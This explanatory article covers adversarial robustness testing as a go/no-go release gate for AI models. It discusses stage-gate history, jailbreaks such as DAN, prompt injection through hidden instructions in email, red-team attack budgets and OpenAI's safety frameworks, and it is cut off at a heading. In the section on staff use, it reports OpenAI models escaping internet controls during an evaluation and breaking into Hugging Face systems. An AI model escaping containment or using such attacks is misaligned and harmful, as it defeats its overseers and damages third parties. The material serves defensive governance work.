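# Adversarial Robustness Testing as a Go/No-Go Release Gate in AI Development Policies

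## What is a release gate, and what does adversarial testing add to it?

A release gate is a fixed decision point that an AI model must pass before it moves to wider use, for example from the research team to the whole staff, or from a small trial to the public. Organisations set out their gates in a lifecycle policy, the written rules for each stage from planning a model to retiring it. Some gates depend on adversarial testing, in which people or programs attack the model on the developer's behalf, and the release goes ahead only if the model withstands the attacks to a stated standard.

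Adversarial testing is a release gate only if the developer commits in advance not to release the model if the attacks succeed too often. Without that commitment, a developer can still run the attacks and either keep the results private or publish them in a system card, the document released with a model that reports its tests and safeguards. Readers of a system card often cannot tell whether the developer made such a commitment.

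### Where the idea comes from

Gates are much older than modern AI. In the 1960s NASA divided its work with contractors on complex space projects into phases and put a formal review at the end of each. *New-product Development Innovation and Commercialization Processes* treats this as the beginning of formal product development processes. Ordinary companies took up the approach in the 1980s. Cooper's *Perspective third-generation new product processes* counts the NASA-based process as the first generation and the companies' "stage-gate" systems as the second.

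Robert Cooper, a management scholar, coined the term, which first appeared in print in 1988. In *The Stage-Gate Model*, he describes a gate as having deliverables that the project team brings, criteria that senior managers use to judge the project, and an output, typically Go, Kill, Hold or Recycle. Managers decide at the gate whether to commit money and people, and Cooper is firm that it is not a status meeting.

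NASA has its own version of these gates, called key decision points. Its systems engineering handbook (NASA, 2019) places them where a project can naturally receive a "go" or a "no-go". A go may carry liens, which are open problems that the project has to clear within an agreed time. A project that fails can fix its deficiencies and try again, or NASA can end it. A directive on space flight projects (NASA, 2024), in effect until December 2025, required each project to have a Decision Authority, one person responsible for deciding whether and how the project proceeds. The decision went into a signed memorandum.

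*Decision Gate (glossary)* in SEBoK, the online reference work for systems engineering, gives the field's general definition of a gate as an approval event with entry and exit criteria, where continuing depends on the decision-makers' agreement.

Applied to an AI model, these traditions give four outcomes:

- **Go.** The developer releases the model as proposed.
- **Go with conditions.** The release proceeds with limits or debts attached, such as access for business customers only, or a repair due within thirty days. This is NASA's lien.
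- **Hold for more evidence.** The tests are incomplete or ambiguous, and the decider wants more before choosing.
- **No-go.** The model does not ship in this form. The developer can change it and come back, or drop it.

Other lists divide the options differently, but the number doesn't matter here. *Life Cycle Stages* (Yokell, Endler and Roedler) lists five, including a return to an earlier stage.

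A gate's ability to stop a release matters. A blocking gate stops the release if the model fails, unless a named person formally accepts the risk. A waiver is the recorded decision to release a model that missed a criterion. In an advisory review, reviewers report what they found, and whoever runs the launch weighs it along with everything else. An advisory review can be very thorough and can persuade a company to cancel a launch, but if nobody acts on a bad result, the release goes ahead, whereas a blocking gate would stop it.

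Critics have long complained that gates are slow. Cooper's own abstract on third-generation processes lists being too time-consuming and too bureaucratic as faults of stage-gate systems. More recently, *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, from the product managers' association PDMA, argued that firms can now use AI to prototype and test in days instead of months, so gates should serve learning more than investment decisions. This is reasonable for gates that protect a company's budget, since a mistaken "go" costs little when prototypes are cheap. It carries less weight for a gate that protects other people. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the model turns out to be easy to misuse, the developer cannot recall the copies.

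### Adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to make it fail. The idea is easiest to see in an image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories.

The accuracy of a classifier that reads road signs for a car is the share of ordinary test pictures it labels correctly. If someone slightly alters a stop sign, the classifier can report a speed limit even though a person still sees a stop sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this among the well-known failures of computer vision. It calls the altered input an adversarial example, meaning a modified sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave.

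The classifier gives the label *f*(*x*) to picture *x*, whose true label is *y*. Accuracy is the probability that *f*(*x*) = *y* for a picture drawn at random from ordinary use. Robust accuracy is the probability that *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for *every* alteration *δ* up to some permitted size *ε*. This is a much harder standard, because a picture counts as an error if even one permitted alteration gets it mislabeled. Robust accuracy can never be higher than ordinary accuracy, because leaving the picture unaltered is one of the permitted choices.

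Suppose the classifier labels 990 of 1,000 signs correctly, and an attacker finds alterations that make it mislabel 600 of those 990. Its ordinary accuracy is 99%, but its robust accuracy is at most 39%. Robust accuracy could be lower still, because the attacker tried only some of the possible alterations and a better attacker might cause more errors. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends always reporting clean and adversarial performance together. The example shows why, since neither figure can be calculated from the other.

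With a chatbot there is no neat *ε*, since a user can type anything. The typical attack is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A famous one is "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), which a security researcher quoted by SecurityWeek cited as a prolific real-world example. Users told the chatbot to play a character exempt from its rules, then asked the character the forbidden question. A chatbot vulnerable to this attack could still get a perfect score on a test made only of plainly worded forbidden questions.

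Robustness also differs from capability. A capability test measures what a model can do when nothing restricts it, such as whether it can give working instructions for making a toxin. A robustness test checks whether safeguards keep that ability from someone who wants it. Safeguards are any measures that prevent or limit harm, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring or restricted access. A model with no knowledge of toxins may be easy to jailbreak but still harmless. The concern is a highly capable model with weak safeguards, and finding one requires both kinds of test.

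CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that people often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. It suggests attacking an unguarded version of the model alongside the guarded one. The comparison helps show whether an attack failed because the safeguard worked or because the model never had the answer.

### Prompt injection

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, but in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim of someone else, who plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, to divert it from the user's task. For example, a person might ask an assistant to summarise a page on which a stranger has hidden, in white text on a white background, an instruction to forward the person's latest emails. Vassilev and colleagues define the weakness as the joining of untrusted input to a prompt that a more trusted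 party wrote. The model receives both as one run of text.

(Their glossary calls the planted kind "indirect" and also recognises a "direct" kind that the user types. Since "jailbreak" already covers much of what users type against a model's rules, it is convenient to keep "prompt injection" for the indirect kind.)

Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as a browser or an email account. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that testers therefore look for harmful actions from an agent, rather than the harmful text they look for from a language model. An agent can reply politely while leaking data through a tool, and a tester who reads only the replies will pass it.

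### Red teaming, and the trouble with a pass

Red teaming means having people or programs attack a model on the organisation's behalf to find its failures. The name comes from American war games, in which "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams". Cybersecurity professionals borrowed it for staff who try to break into their employer's systems, and AI developers borrowed it from them. The AI version is looser, and participants in a CSET workshop in December 2024 acknowledged that the field had no best practices for it.

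Red teaming gives a release gate evidence that ordinary testing cannot, by showing how the model performs when someone is trying to make it fail. According to CSET, it can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Engineers at a spaceflight review mostly avoid this problem, because a valve that passes its pressure test will face the same physics on launch day. After release, a model that survived two weeks of attack will face people with more time and different ideas, some of whom will have read about the attacks that failed.

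The claim that a model withstood attack is incomplete without an attack budget and a release candidate. The attack budget is the attempts, time, skill, access and computing power that the attackers had. The release candidate is the exact model version, with its safeguards and settings, that the developer proposes to release. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a system that passes at deployment may fail after a model upgrade, and that new tools and changed prompts also alter what an agent can do.

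### What turns testing into a gate

Developers run adversarial tests on their models at many points. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, security guidance from the research institute RAND, includes evaluation, red teaming and safety testing in all four of its phases, from design to operation. Most of that work can be valuable even if no decision depends on it. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) argues that a red-team report can reveal unsafe behaviour, but someone must still decide whether the risk is acceptable, and something must enforce the decision.

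Together, the older definitions of a gate and the distinctive features of adversarial testing require a policy to contain six things. The right-hand column of the table shows how Quillmere, an invented company, might write them. Quillmere sells an assistant that reads customers' email and can send replies.

| Part | What the policy must settle | Quillmere's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, and which changes to them, go through the gate | Every version that customers will use, updates included |
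| Named tests | What the attackers try, with what budget | 200 prompt-injection tasks, up to ten attempts at each, by a red team that can send email to the test inbox |
| Criterion fixed in advance | Which result counts as a pass | The attackers succeed on no more than 4 of the 200 tasks |
| Named decider | Who applies the criterion | The head of security |
| Consequence for failure | What happens after a miss | No release, unless the chief executive signs a waiver |
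| Record | What remains on file | A signed memo with the results, the decision and the reasons |

Published guidance and policies often supply only some of these parts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends turning every attack that a red team discovers into an automated test, and requiring each new deployment to pass the full set before release. This rule covers scope, tests, criterion and consequence, but not who decides or what records to keep. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) asks developers of high-risk systems to document the attackers' capabilities, their access to tools and the "success criteria". Those criteria define when an attack has worked, for instance when data leaks, but they don't set a pass mark for how many successful attacks are too many.

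A general promise to test is looser still, because a developer could keep it and still release a model that failed every test. The safety policy of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, stated that "we continually evaluate and improve robustness to adversarial attacks". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 10% for proof that its safeguards were sufficient, and recommended that it explain in more detail how it evaluates robustness and provide proof in advance.

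Of the six parts, the criterion fixed in advance is probably the easiest to underrate. Once a result is in, everyone knows which pass mark would allow the launch, and it is hard to argue about the mark without arguing about the launch. The Association for Project Management's *Integrated Review Gates* lists countering "green bias", the habit of reporting a project as on track when it is not, among the purposes of a gate review.

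### One result, two procedures

Quillmere plans to launch a new version on a Thursday. On the Monday before, its red team reports that attacks succeeded on 14 of the 200 tasks. The attack success rate, here the share of attacked tasks on which the attack succeeded, is 7%.

The policy in the table allows no more than 4 successful attacks, and the red team had 14, so the head of security records a no-go. The launch is delayed while engineers change the assistant to ask the customer before it writes to any new address. The red team attacks the changed version with the same budget, this time looking for ways around the question, and succeeds on 3 tasks. The head of security records a go, on condition that the team repeats the test in a month. The chief executive could instead have kept the launch date by signing a waiver on the Monday. The release would then have gone out with the 7% weakness,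 and the waiver would have recorded who accepted it.

Suppose Quillmere has the same red team but only an advisory review. At Tuesday's launch meeting, the 14 successful attacks are one agenda item among several. The product lead points out that some of the attacks took ten attempts, that no customer has reported anything similar, and that a competitor launches next week. All of this may be true, and a 7% success rate may even be tolerable for this product. The people at the meeting schedule a fix for the next version, and the assistant ships on Thursday. Nobody has broken a rule, but nobody can establish afterwards whether the model failed, because Quillmere never decided what would count as failure.

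A more cautious product lead might have delayed the launch because of the same report. Customers would then have been as safe as under the gate for as long as that person held the job.

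## Where does the gate sit in the development lifecycle?

The gate comes late, after the developer has built the model but before many people depend on it. By then, earlier decisions have determined much of what the gate can catch. The red team tests for the attacks that somebody planned for, and whoever makes the release decision judges the version the red team attacked.

Companies divide the lifecycle differently. The table follows Quillmere, the fictional email-assistant company, through eight phases and lists, for each one, the document that people in the next phase need.

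| Phase | What Quillmere's staff do | Document they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping and threat model | Decide what the assistant may do, who might attack it and why | Threat model: strangers who can email a customer and want the customer's data |
| Development tests | Attack early versions and repair what breaks | List of known weaknesses and the attacks that exposed them |
| Freezing the release candidate | Stop changing the model, its instructions, its filters and its tool permissions | Manifest that identifies every part of the candidate |
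| Validation | Attack the frozen candidate with the agreed budget | Test report |
| The gate | Compare the report with the pass mark | Signed decision, with any conditions |
| Staged release | Give the assistant to 50 customers, then 5,000, then everyone | Record of problems at each step |
| Monitoring | Watch logs and customer complaints for signs of attack | Incident reports |
| Retesting | Compare each change or incident with a list of triggers | Order to go back to an earlier phase, or a note explaining why nobody needs to |

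The threat model is important because it determines which attacks the red team tests. Quillmere's red team can send email to the test inbox because the threat model names strangers as the attackers. If it had covered only dishonest customers, the red team would have spent its two weeks on jailbreaks, and the assistant could have passed despite its weakness to prompt injection.

Development tests and validation can use the same tools, but validation needs some attacks that the engineers have not seen. Engineers fix the weaknesses they find during development tests, so the finished candidate will do well against the attacks used in those tests.

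Freezing is the phase a busy team is most tempted to skip, because there is always another improvement to make. If engineers adjust the filters while the red team is working, the report describes a mixture of versions, perhaps none of which will ship. A repair after a failed gate also creates a new candidate, so Quillmere's red team had to attack the repaired assistant again from the start.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

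Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes many of these phases. It covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of AI capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI still used the old framework to classify its Astra model in *Path to Astra*.

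Scoping starts from threat models, which describe how each ability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI uses them to set two capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches "High" in biology if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

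The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally;
- any agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only staff will use it;
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, if the change makes the old reports no longer reasonably applicable;
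- a small update, or a distilled model (a smaller model that learns to imitate a larger one), with an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

Every covered model then goes through automated capability tests. For each test, OpenAI sets a score in advance that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. The testers try to get as much out of the model as a capable attacker could, using the highest settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

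Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study, which might include expert red teaming or laboratory trials. The tested version may never reach customers, since OpenAI sometimes needs to test a separate variant that doesn't refuse requests. The report therefore describes the capabilities that safeguards must contain, but provides little evidence of how well the safeguards work.

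Once a model has crossed a threshold, staff need a **Safeguards Report**. It lists the safeguards that should block each route to severe harm, gives evidence of how well they work, and assesses the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with them in place. It should also state notable limitations in the evidence. For each safeguard, OpenAI commits to choosing how to measure its effectiveness and what level it must reach.

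Adversarial robustness enters the framework through the Safeguards Report, which can argue that malicious users cannot get at the dangerous ability because the model refuses harmful requests and withstands jailbreaks. The report can also argue that monitoring will catch misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people will have access.

Once it has both reports, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones or a more restricted release. These options roughly correspond to go, hold and no-go in older gate systems. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

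In this framework, adversarial testing comes after a capability test. A model that stays below High can pass with no jailbreak result, although OpenAI's other safety work may well produce one. A model above High with mediocre resistance to jailbreaks could also pass if monitoring or restricted access compensates. This order is reasonable for bioweapons, because a model that knows nothing useful about them has nothing to leak. It would be a bad order for Quillmere, because a stranger's email can trick even a less capable assistant into forwarding someone's bank statements, regardless of its scientific ability.

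OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European rules, states the consequence of failure more bluntly. If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, the company does not deploy the model unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. If it accepts the risk, it documents why, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may stop holding. Recording these conditions before launch is useful because people who later want to avoid a retest will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected one.

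### When an old report stops applying

A test report describes one system in one setting, so a lifecycle policy needs a rule for when the report expires. Under the Preparedness Framework, old reports may no longer apply after changes such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), releasing its weights, or adding significant new features. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. Evidence that safeguards are not working as expected also leads to a review. A model that OpenAI makes by compressing or fine-tuning one that was below High normally needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its ability has risen significantly.

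The Frontier Governance Framework adds triggers for models that fall under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI commits to reassessing the risks and updating its report to regulators if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting those risks. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's abilities, new integrations that increase the risk, and a serious incident. For its most capable models, it also considers every six months whether the report needs updating. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, a more capable model is coming within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code of practice.

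The exemption for unchanged capabilities suits a capability report better than a robustness result, because attackers learn. A jailbreak that nobody had found in January may be common knowledge by June, making the same model easier to break than its report suggests. The broader rule about an undermined basis could catch this, but only if someone at the company notices and argues that the rule applies.

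A similar gap appears when an update weakens a model's refusals without changing its abilities, as might happen if engineers retrain it to be less prudish. OpenAI's examples mostly concern greater ability or wider access. A sensible reading is that the old Safeguards Report no longer covers such an update, but adding the case to OpenAI's examples would help.

Quillmere would do better to define its triggers by what a change lets an attacker do. The list should include new model versions, new tools, rewritten instructions, loosened filters and published attacks on similar products. If Quillmere connects the assistant to customers' calendars, the model's weights don't change, but a stranger can now hide instructions in a meeting invitation, which the previous red team never tried.

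### Gates in software pipelines

People forget rules, especially when updates are frequent, so software teams can automate part of the gate in the deployment pipeline, the chain of programs that carries a change from an engineer's computer to the live product. Moving a candidate to the next environment, such as from testing to live use, is called promotion. A promotion gate is a program that checks for the required evidence and blocks the candidate if any is missing.

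Quillmere's rule might look like this:

*promote* = (manifest matches the one in the test report) AND (report is under 30 days old) AND (successful attacks ≤ 4 of 200) AND (decision carries a valid signature)

All four conditions have to be true. Suppose an engineer loosens a filter after the red team has finished. The candidate's manifest no longer matches the manifest in the report, so the pipeline stops, even though the report itself is excellent. It also stops if there is no report. A pipeline that looked only for *bad* results would let an untested model straight through, because an untested model has no bad results. (Quillmere's policy also allows the chief executive to sign a waiver, so a real version would need a way to accept one and keep it on file.)

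*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how engineers put principles such as safety and accountability into working systems. In the designs it describes, engineers translate legal, safety and ethical requirements into machine-readable rules. At important stages, a program called a policy engine checks the model's configuration and monitoring results against those rules. If the model misses a safety threshold or lacks a verifiable record of where it came from, the pipeline can block the update.

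Most of this is still some way from everyday use. Nirujan and colleagues found many proposed architectures and prototypes, but fewer studies that evaluated them in realistic production settings. Existing tools also rarely connect what happens to a live model with the records of how engineers built it and the people accountable for it. Choosing the studies took a lot of judgment. When two of the reviewers read the full texts, their agreement on what to include was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled the conflicts by discussion. Other reviewers might have chosen a different 44 studies, but they probably wouldn't have found many field trials.

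*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, May 2026) describes a pipeline with human review for AI systems that help analysts search a company's records for signs of intrusion. The AI system proposes searches, and a "query broker" checks them against approved templates and policies before they run. An engineering review board decides whether the system remains a proof of concept, moves to shadow mode, where it runs alongside the analysts' normal work, or enters controlled production. Stronger claims about the system need stronger evidence, starting with tests of the software itself and moving up through replays of past incidents and exercises with attackers to results from limited live use.

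De La Cruz and colleagues, who developed the broker, claim only that its design is plausible and ready for controlled evaluation, not that they have shown it works in production across several companies. Their board also governs a way of using AI at work, so applying it to model releases would extend it beyond its original purpose. The idea that carries over most easily is to require more evidence for a larger rollout. Quillmere might accept a small red-team exercise before giving the assistant to 50 customers, and ask for more before giving it to everyone.

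With either kind of pipeline gate, people still have to judge the tests. Software can confirm that a report exists, covers the right candidate and gives a number below the limit, but it cannot easily assess whether the red team was competent.

### Before staff use as well as before release

Developers who place the gate just before public release are assuming that a model is harmless until then. That assumption looked much weaker after July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so it would never have reached a pre-release gate. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model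 could do.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes problems with a model trained for long-running tasks. When a limited number of staff used the model, it failed in new ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

Both cases support controls before staff use, but neither does so straightforwardly. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, so a gate between research and staff use would have come too late. In the other case, the existing tests missed the problem, so a gate built on them would have let the model pass. The limited trial by staff exposed the problem.

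OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

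The reviews have different requirements. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the isolation. Staff use is much riskier because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check whether the model tries to bypass security restrictions. Others replay records of work with Codex, the company's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. OpenAI also gives staff the same filters that the public will get, which block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

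More adversarial testing comes before public release. For its most advanced models, OpenAI rechecks robustness with an automated system that tries attacks. Outside testers examine the most capable ones, and staff review monitoring alerts from internal use. This timing makes sense because most hostile users gain access at public release. The earlier review focuses more on models that cause trouble without being asked to.

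In 2025, the Preparedness Framework already required safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of any model with High cyber ability. A model that reached Critical needed safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI meant to release it.

By September 2026 OpenAI was considering a still earlier checkpoint. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback). OpenAI was still working on the framework that would codify this. A checkpoint at that stage could at least have applied to the model that broke into Hugging Face.

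### A minimum testing period

A developer can hold a review before staff use a model and still rush it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes a legal minimum time for testing. For each checkpoint, a saved state of the model during training, the developer would file a hash with an auditor. The hash is a short fingerprint of the checkpoint's exact weights. For a fixed number of days after the filing, the developer could use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that involve long tasks, memory or swarms of agents, take longer to show up.

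The rule would apply to a family of models once any checkpoint in it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, for example if a newly patched model could counter another that was already doing damage.

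The developer could keep training during the wait. annawang considered blocking the next checkpoint too, but thought this would encourage companies to submit fewer checkpoints for testing and let improved training methods accumulate unused, which could lead to a sudden jump later.

A hash of the weights is a neat way to freeze part of a release candidate, but it covers only the weights. If the developer switched off a filter on the eleventh day, the hash would be the same. A waiting period is also not a gate in itself, because a model could fail every test during its ten days and still go to staff on the eleventh, unless another rule defined failure. The proposal mentions a variant in which the wait lasts until the developer meets some condition, which would be much closer to a gate. A minimum period does give the red team time, which is part of its attack budget and an obvious thing to cut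 when a launch is late.

At the end of November the idea gained a more prominent supporter in Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits on AI that improves itself among five principles for legislation. It proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. Anthropic has committed to 14 days.

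Amodei wants the wait mainly to slow AI progress, and most of the objections are about whether it would. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers kept working with the best AI already in use, which was only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judged that capping the share of computing power used to make AI more capable would be about as good as a deployment lag, or slightly better, and that combining the two would be best if politically feasible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued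 that Amodei's plan does not go far enough, since making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

These are serious objections to using the wait to slow AI development. They matter less if the wait is for testing, because 60 days of attacks may expose a dangerous weakness even if they barely delay superintelligence. The forecast does show that 60 days of testing could set research back by less than 60 days, since research continues in the meantime.

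Other critics would put public release before internal use. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the waiting period but wants the model to be public for at least 90 days before it helps build its successor. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research, so that outsiders could see what the companies had. The public would test a model harder than any red team could. But it would also be exposed, before the developer's own researchers, to any dangers the release gate had missed.

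## What is attacked at the gate, and how is the result measured?

Before a release, the red team acts as the people who will attack the model afterwards, so it bases its test plan on the threat model. The kind of attacker determines how much skill and time the red team needs, the attacker's access determines what the red team may access, and the attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack.

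| Attacker | Access | What the red team does | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger who wants a Quillmere customer's data | Can send email to the customer | Sends emails with hidden instructions | The assistant sends out private data |
| A chatbot user who wants to break into a company | Can type anything and read the replies | Tries jailbreaks, including over long conversations | The model supplies code that an expert judges usable |
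| Someone who downloads a model's published weights | Can change the model itself | Trains away the refusals, then asks for help | The altered model gives dangerous help |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. A "white-box" attacker can read the model's weights and calculate how a change to the input would alter the output. The other two work from outside the model, but one can also see the scores it assigns to possible outputs, which help the attacker judge whether an attack is getting closer to success. Quillmere's stranger has even less information, and may never see what the assistant did with the email.

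The red team should usually know more than the attackers it imitates. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human red teamers the details of every defence in the system. Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows the design. The assumption suits AI because the public will have far longer than the red team to work out how a system is designed.

### The bare model or the whole product

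A red team can attack the model alone, or the model together with its filters, monitoring and other safeguards. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) target the model alone. OpenAI notes that these tests measure only one layer of its defences, because the product also has classifiers that make harmful help much harder to get.

A bare-model test shows engineers how much they are relying on those other layers. The release decision needs a test of the release candidate with its safeguards, tools and settings, since that is what attackers will face. The bare model can look worse than the product, because filters would have stopped some of the attacks. It can also look better, as in CSET's example of an app that exchanges data with a weather service or a search engine, where attacking the language model alone would miss weaknesses in the connection. If the developer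 publishes the weights, the release candidate is the bare model.

System cards can mix results from tests with and without safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI also published a prompt-injection test that Gray Swan, a security company, ran on a version with safeguards switched on. That result and the jailbreak results come from different systems as well as different attacks.

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI stopped measuring safeguards by how much they lower a model's scores on dangerous-capability tests. It replaced this approach with a more thorough assessment of each safeguard. In the change log, OpenAI calls the old approach "flawed" but does not explain the flaw.

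The likely problem is that capability tests use undisguised questions. Suppose a model without safeguards correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about dangerous laboratory work. With safeguards, it refuses 95 and answers 4 correctly. The drop shows only that the model refuses people who ask openly. Someone who hides the same questions in a role-play might still get most of the 80 correct answers, so the low score may overstate the protection.

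### Robust accuracy in image classifiers

For an image classifier, the threat model includes the limit *ε* on how much the attacker may alter the picture. Testers commonly measure an alteration by the largest change to any one pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and *ε* is 8, the attacker may change the brightness of every pixel by up to 8, which a person would hardly notice.

That limit doesn't fit some real attacks. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels a lot and leaves the rest unchanged, so a classifier could be very robust under the 8-step limit and still misread the sign. Jiang and colleagues describe how attacks have spread from small pixel changes to physical objects and changes of meaning. Somebody has to decide which of these attacks the gate covers.

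Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted alteration. Testers cannot try every alteration, so they run an attack that searches for one that causes an error, and count the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. The result is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss alterations that cause errors. If testers use several attacks, they should count a picture as an error when any of them succeeds.

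In the earlier road-sign example, an attacker lowered the classifier's accuracy from 99% to 39%. Suppose a less thorough tester had only added random noise within the same limit, *ε*, and this caused 20 new errors in 1,000 signs. That tester would have reported 97% accuracy for the same classifier. The results differ only because the attacker searched harder for inputs that cause errors.

Another weakness of a fixed set of altered pictures is that engineers can train on it. According to Nasr and colleagues, classifiers trained on weak or ready-made alterations quickly failed against attackers who adapted. Training gave meaningful robustness only when it kept searching for new harmful alterations, and then only against the kind of attack used in training.

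### Counting successes against language models

Testers usually report an attack success rate for a language model or agent. They can calculate it per attempt, as the share of all attempts that succeed, or per task, as the share of attacked tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds. The two rates can differ greatly.

Quillmere's red team succeeded on 14 of 200 tasks, with up to ten attempts at each. It made all ten attempts on the 186 tasks where it failed, or 1,860 in total. If the 14 successes took six attempts each on average, the team made 1,944 attempts overall. The attack success rate is 7% per task but, on that assumption, only about 0.7% per attempt, and a developer eager to launch will be tempted to quote the lower figure.

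If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the success rate per attempt, *p*, is 1% and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are rarely independent, though. A 10% rate per attempt could mean that attacks always succeed on one task in ten and never on the others, in which case the rate per task is also 10%. It could also mean that each attempt has a 10% chance of success on every task, in which case ten attempts would break about 65% of the tasks. Testers therefore have to measure the per-task rate directly.

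The Astra card contains both kinds of figure. In OpenAI's own test of prompt injection, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, averaged per query, up from 96.23%, which means 0.21% of attempts succeeded. In Gray Swan's test, which used 1,810 selected attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The different ways of counting explain part of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5%, since 15 independent attempts at 0.21% each would have about a 3% chance of at least one success. The rest presumably comes from Gray Swan's different attacks and scenarios.

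The per-task figure is the better guide for most products because an attacker can usually try again. OpenAI uses this stricter standard in one of its jailbreak tests, where an attacker gets *n* attempts and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The resulting curve shows how protection declines as *n* grows.

The number of attempts is only part of an attack budget, because the work in one attempt varies widely between methods. Nasr and colleagues describe an older automated attack that uses 256,000 queries to the model (500 steps of 512 queries each) to write one short string of text. Their own automated attacker, an AI model trained by reinforcement learning, had 160 attempts at each task, in 32 sessions of five. A human expert might spend a morning on three attempts. A budget of "ten attempts" means little unless the plan also states who or what the attacker is,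 how long it has and what it can see.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

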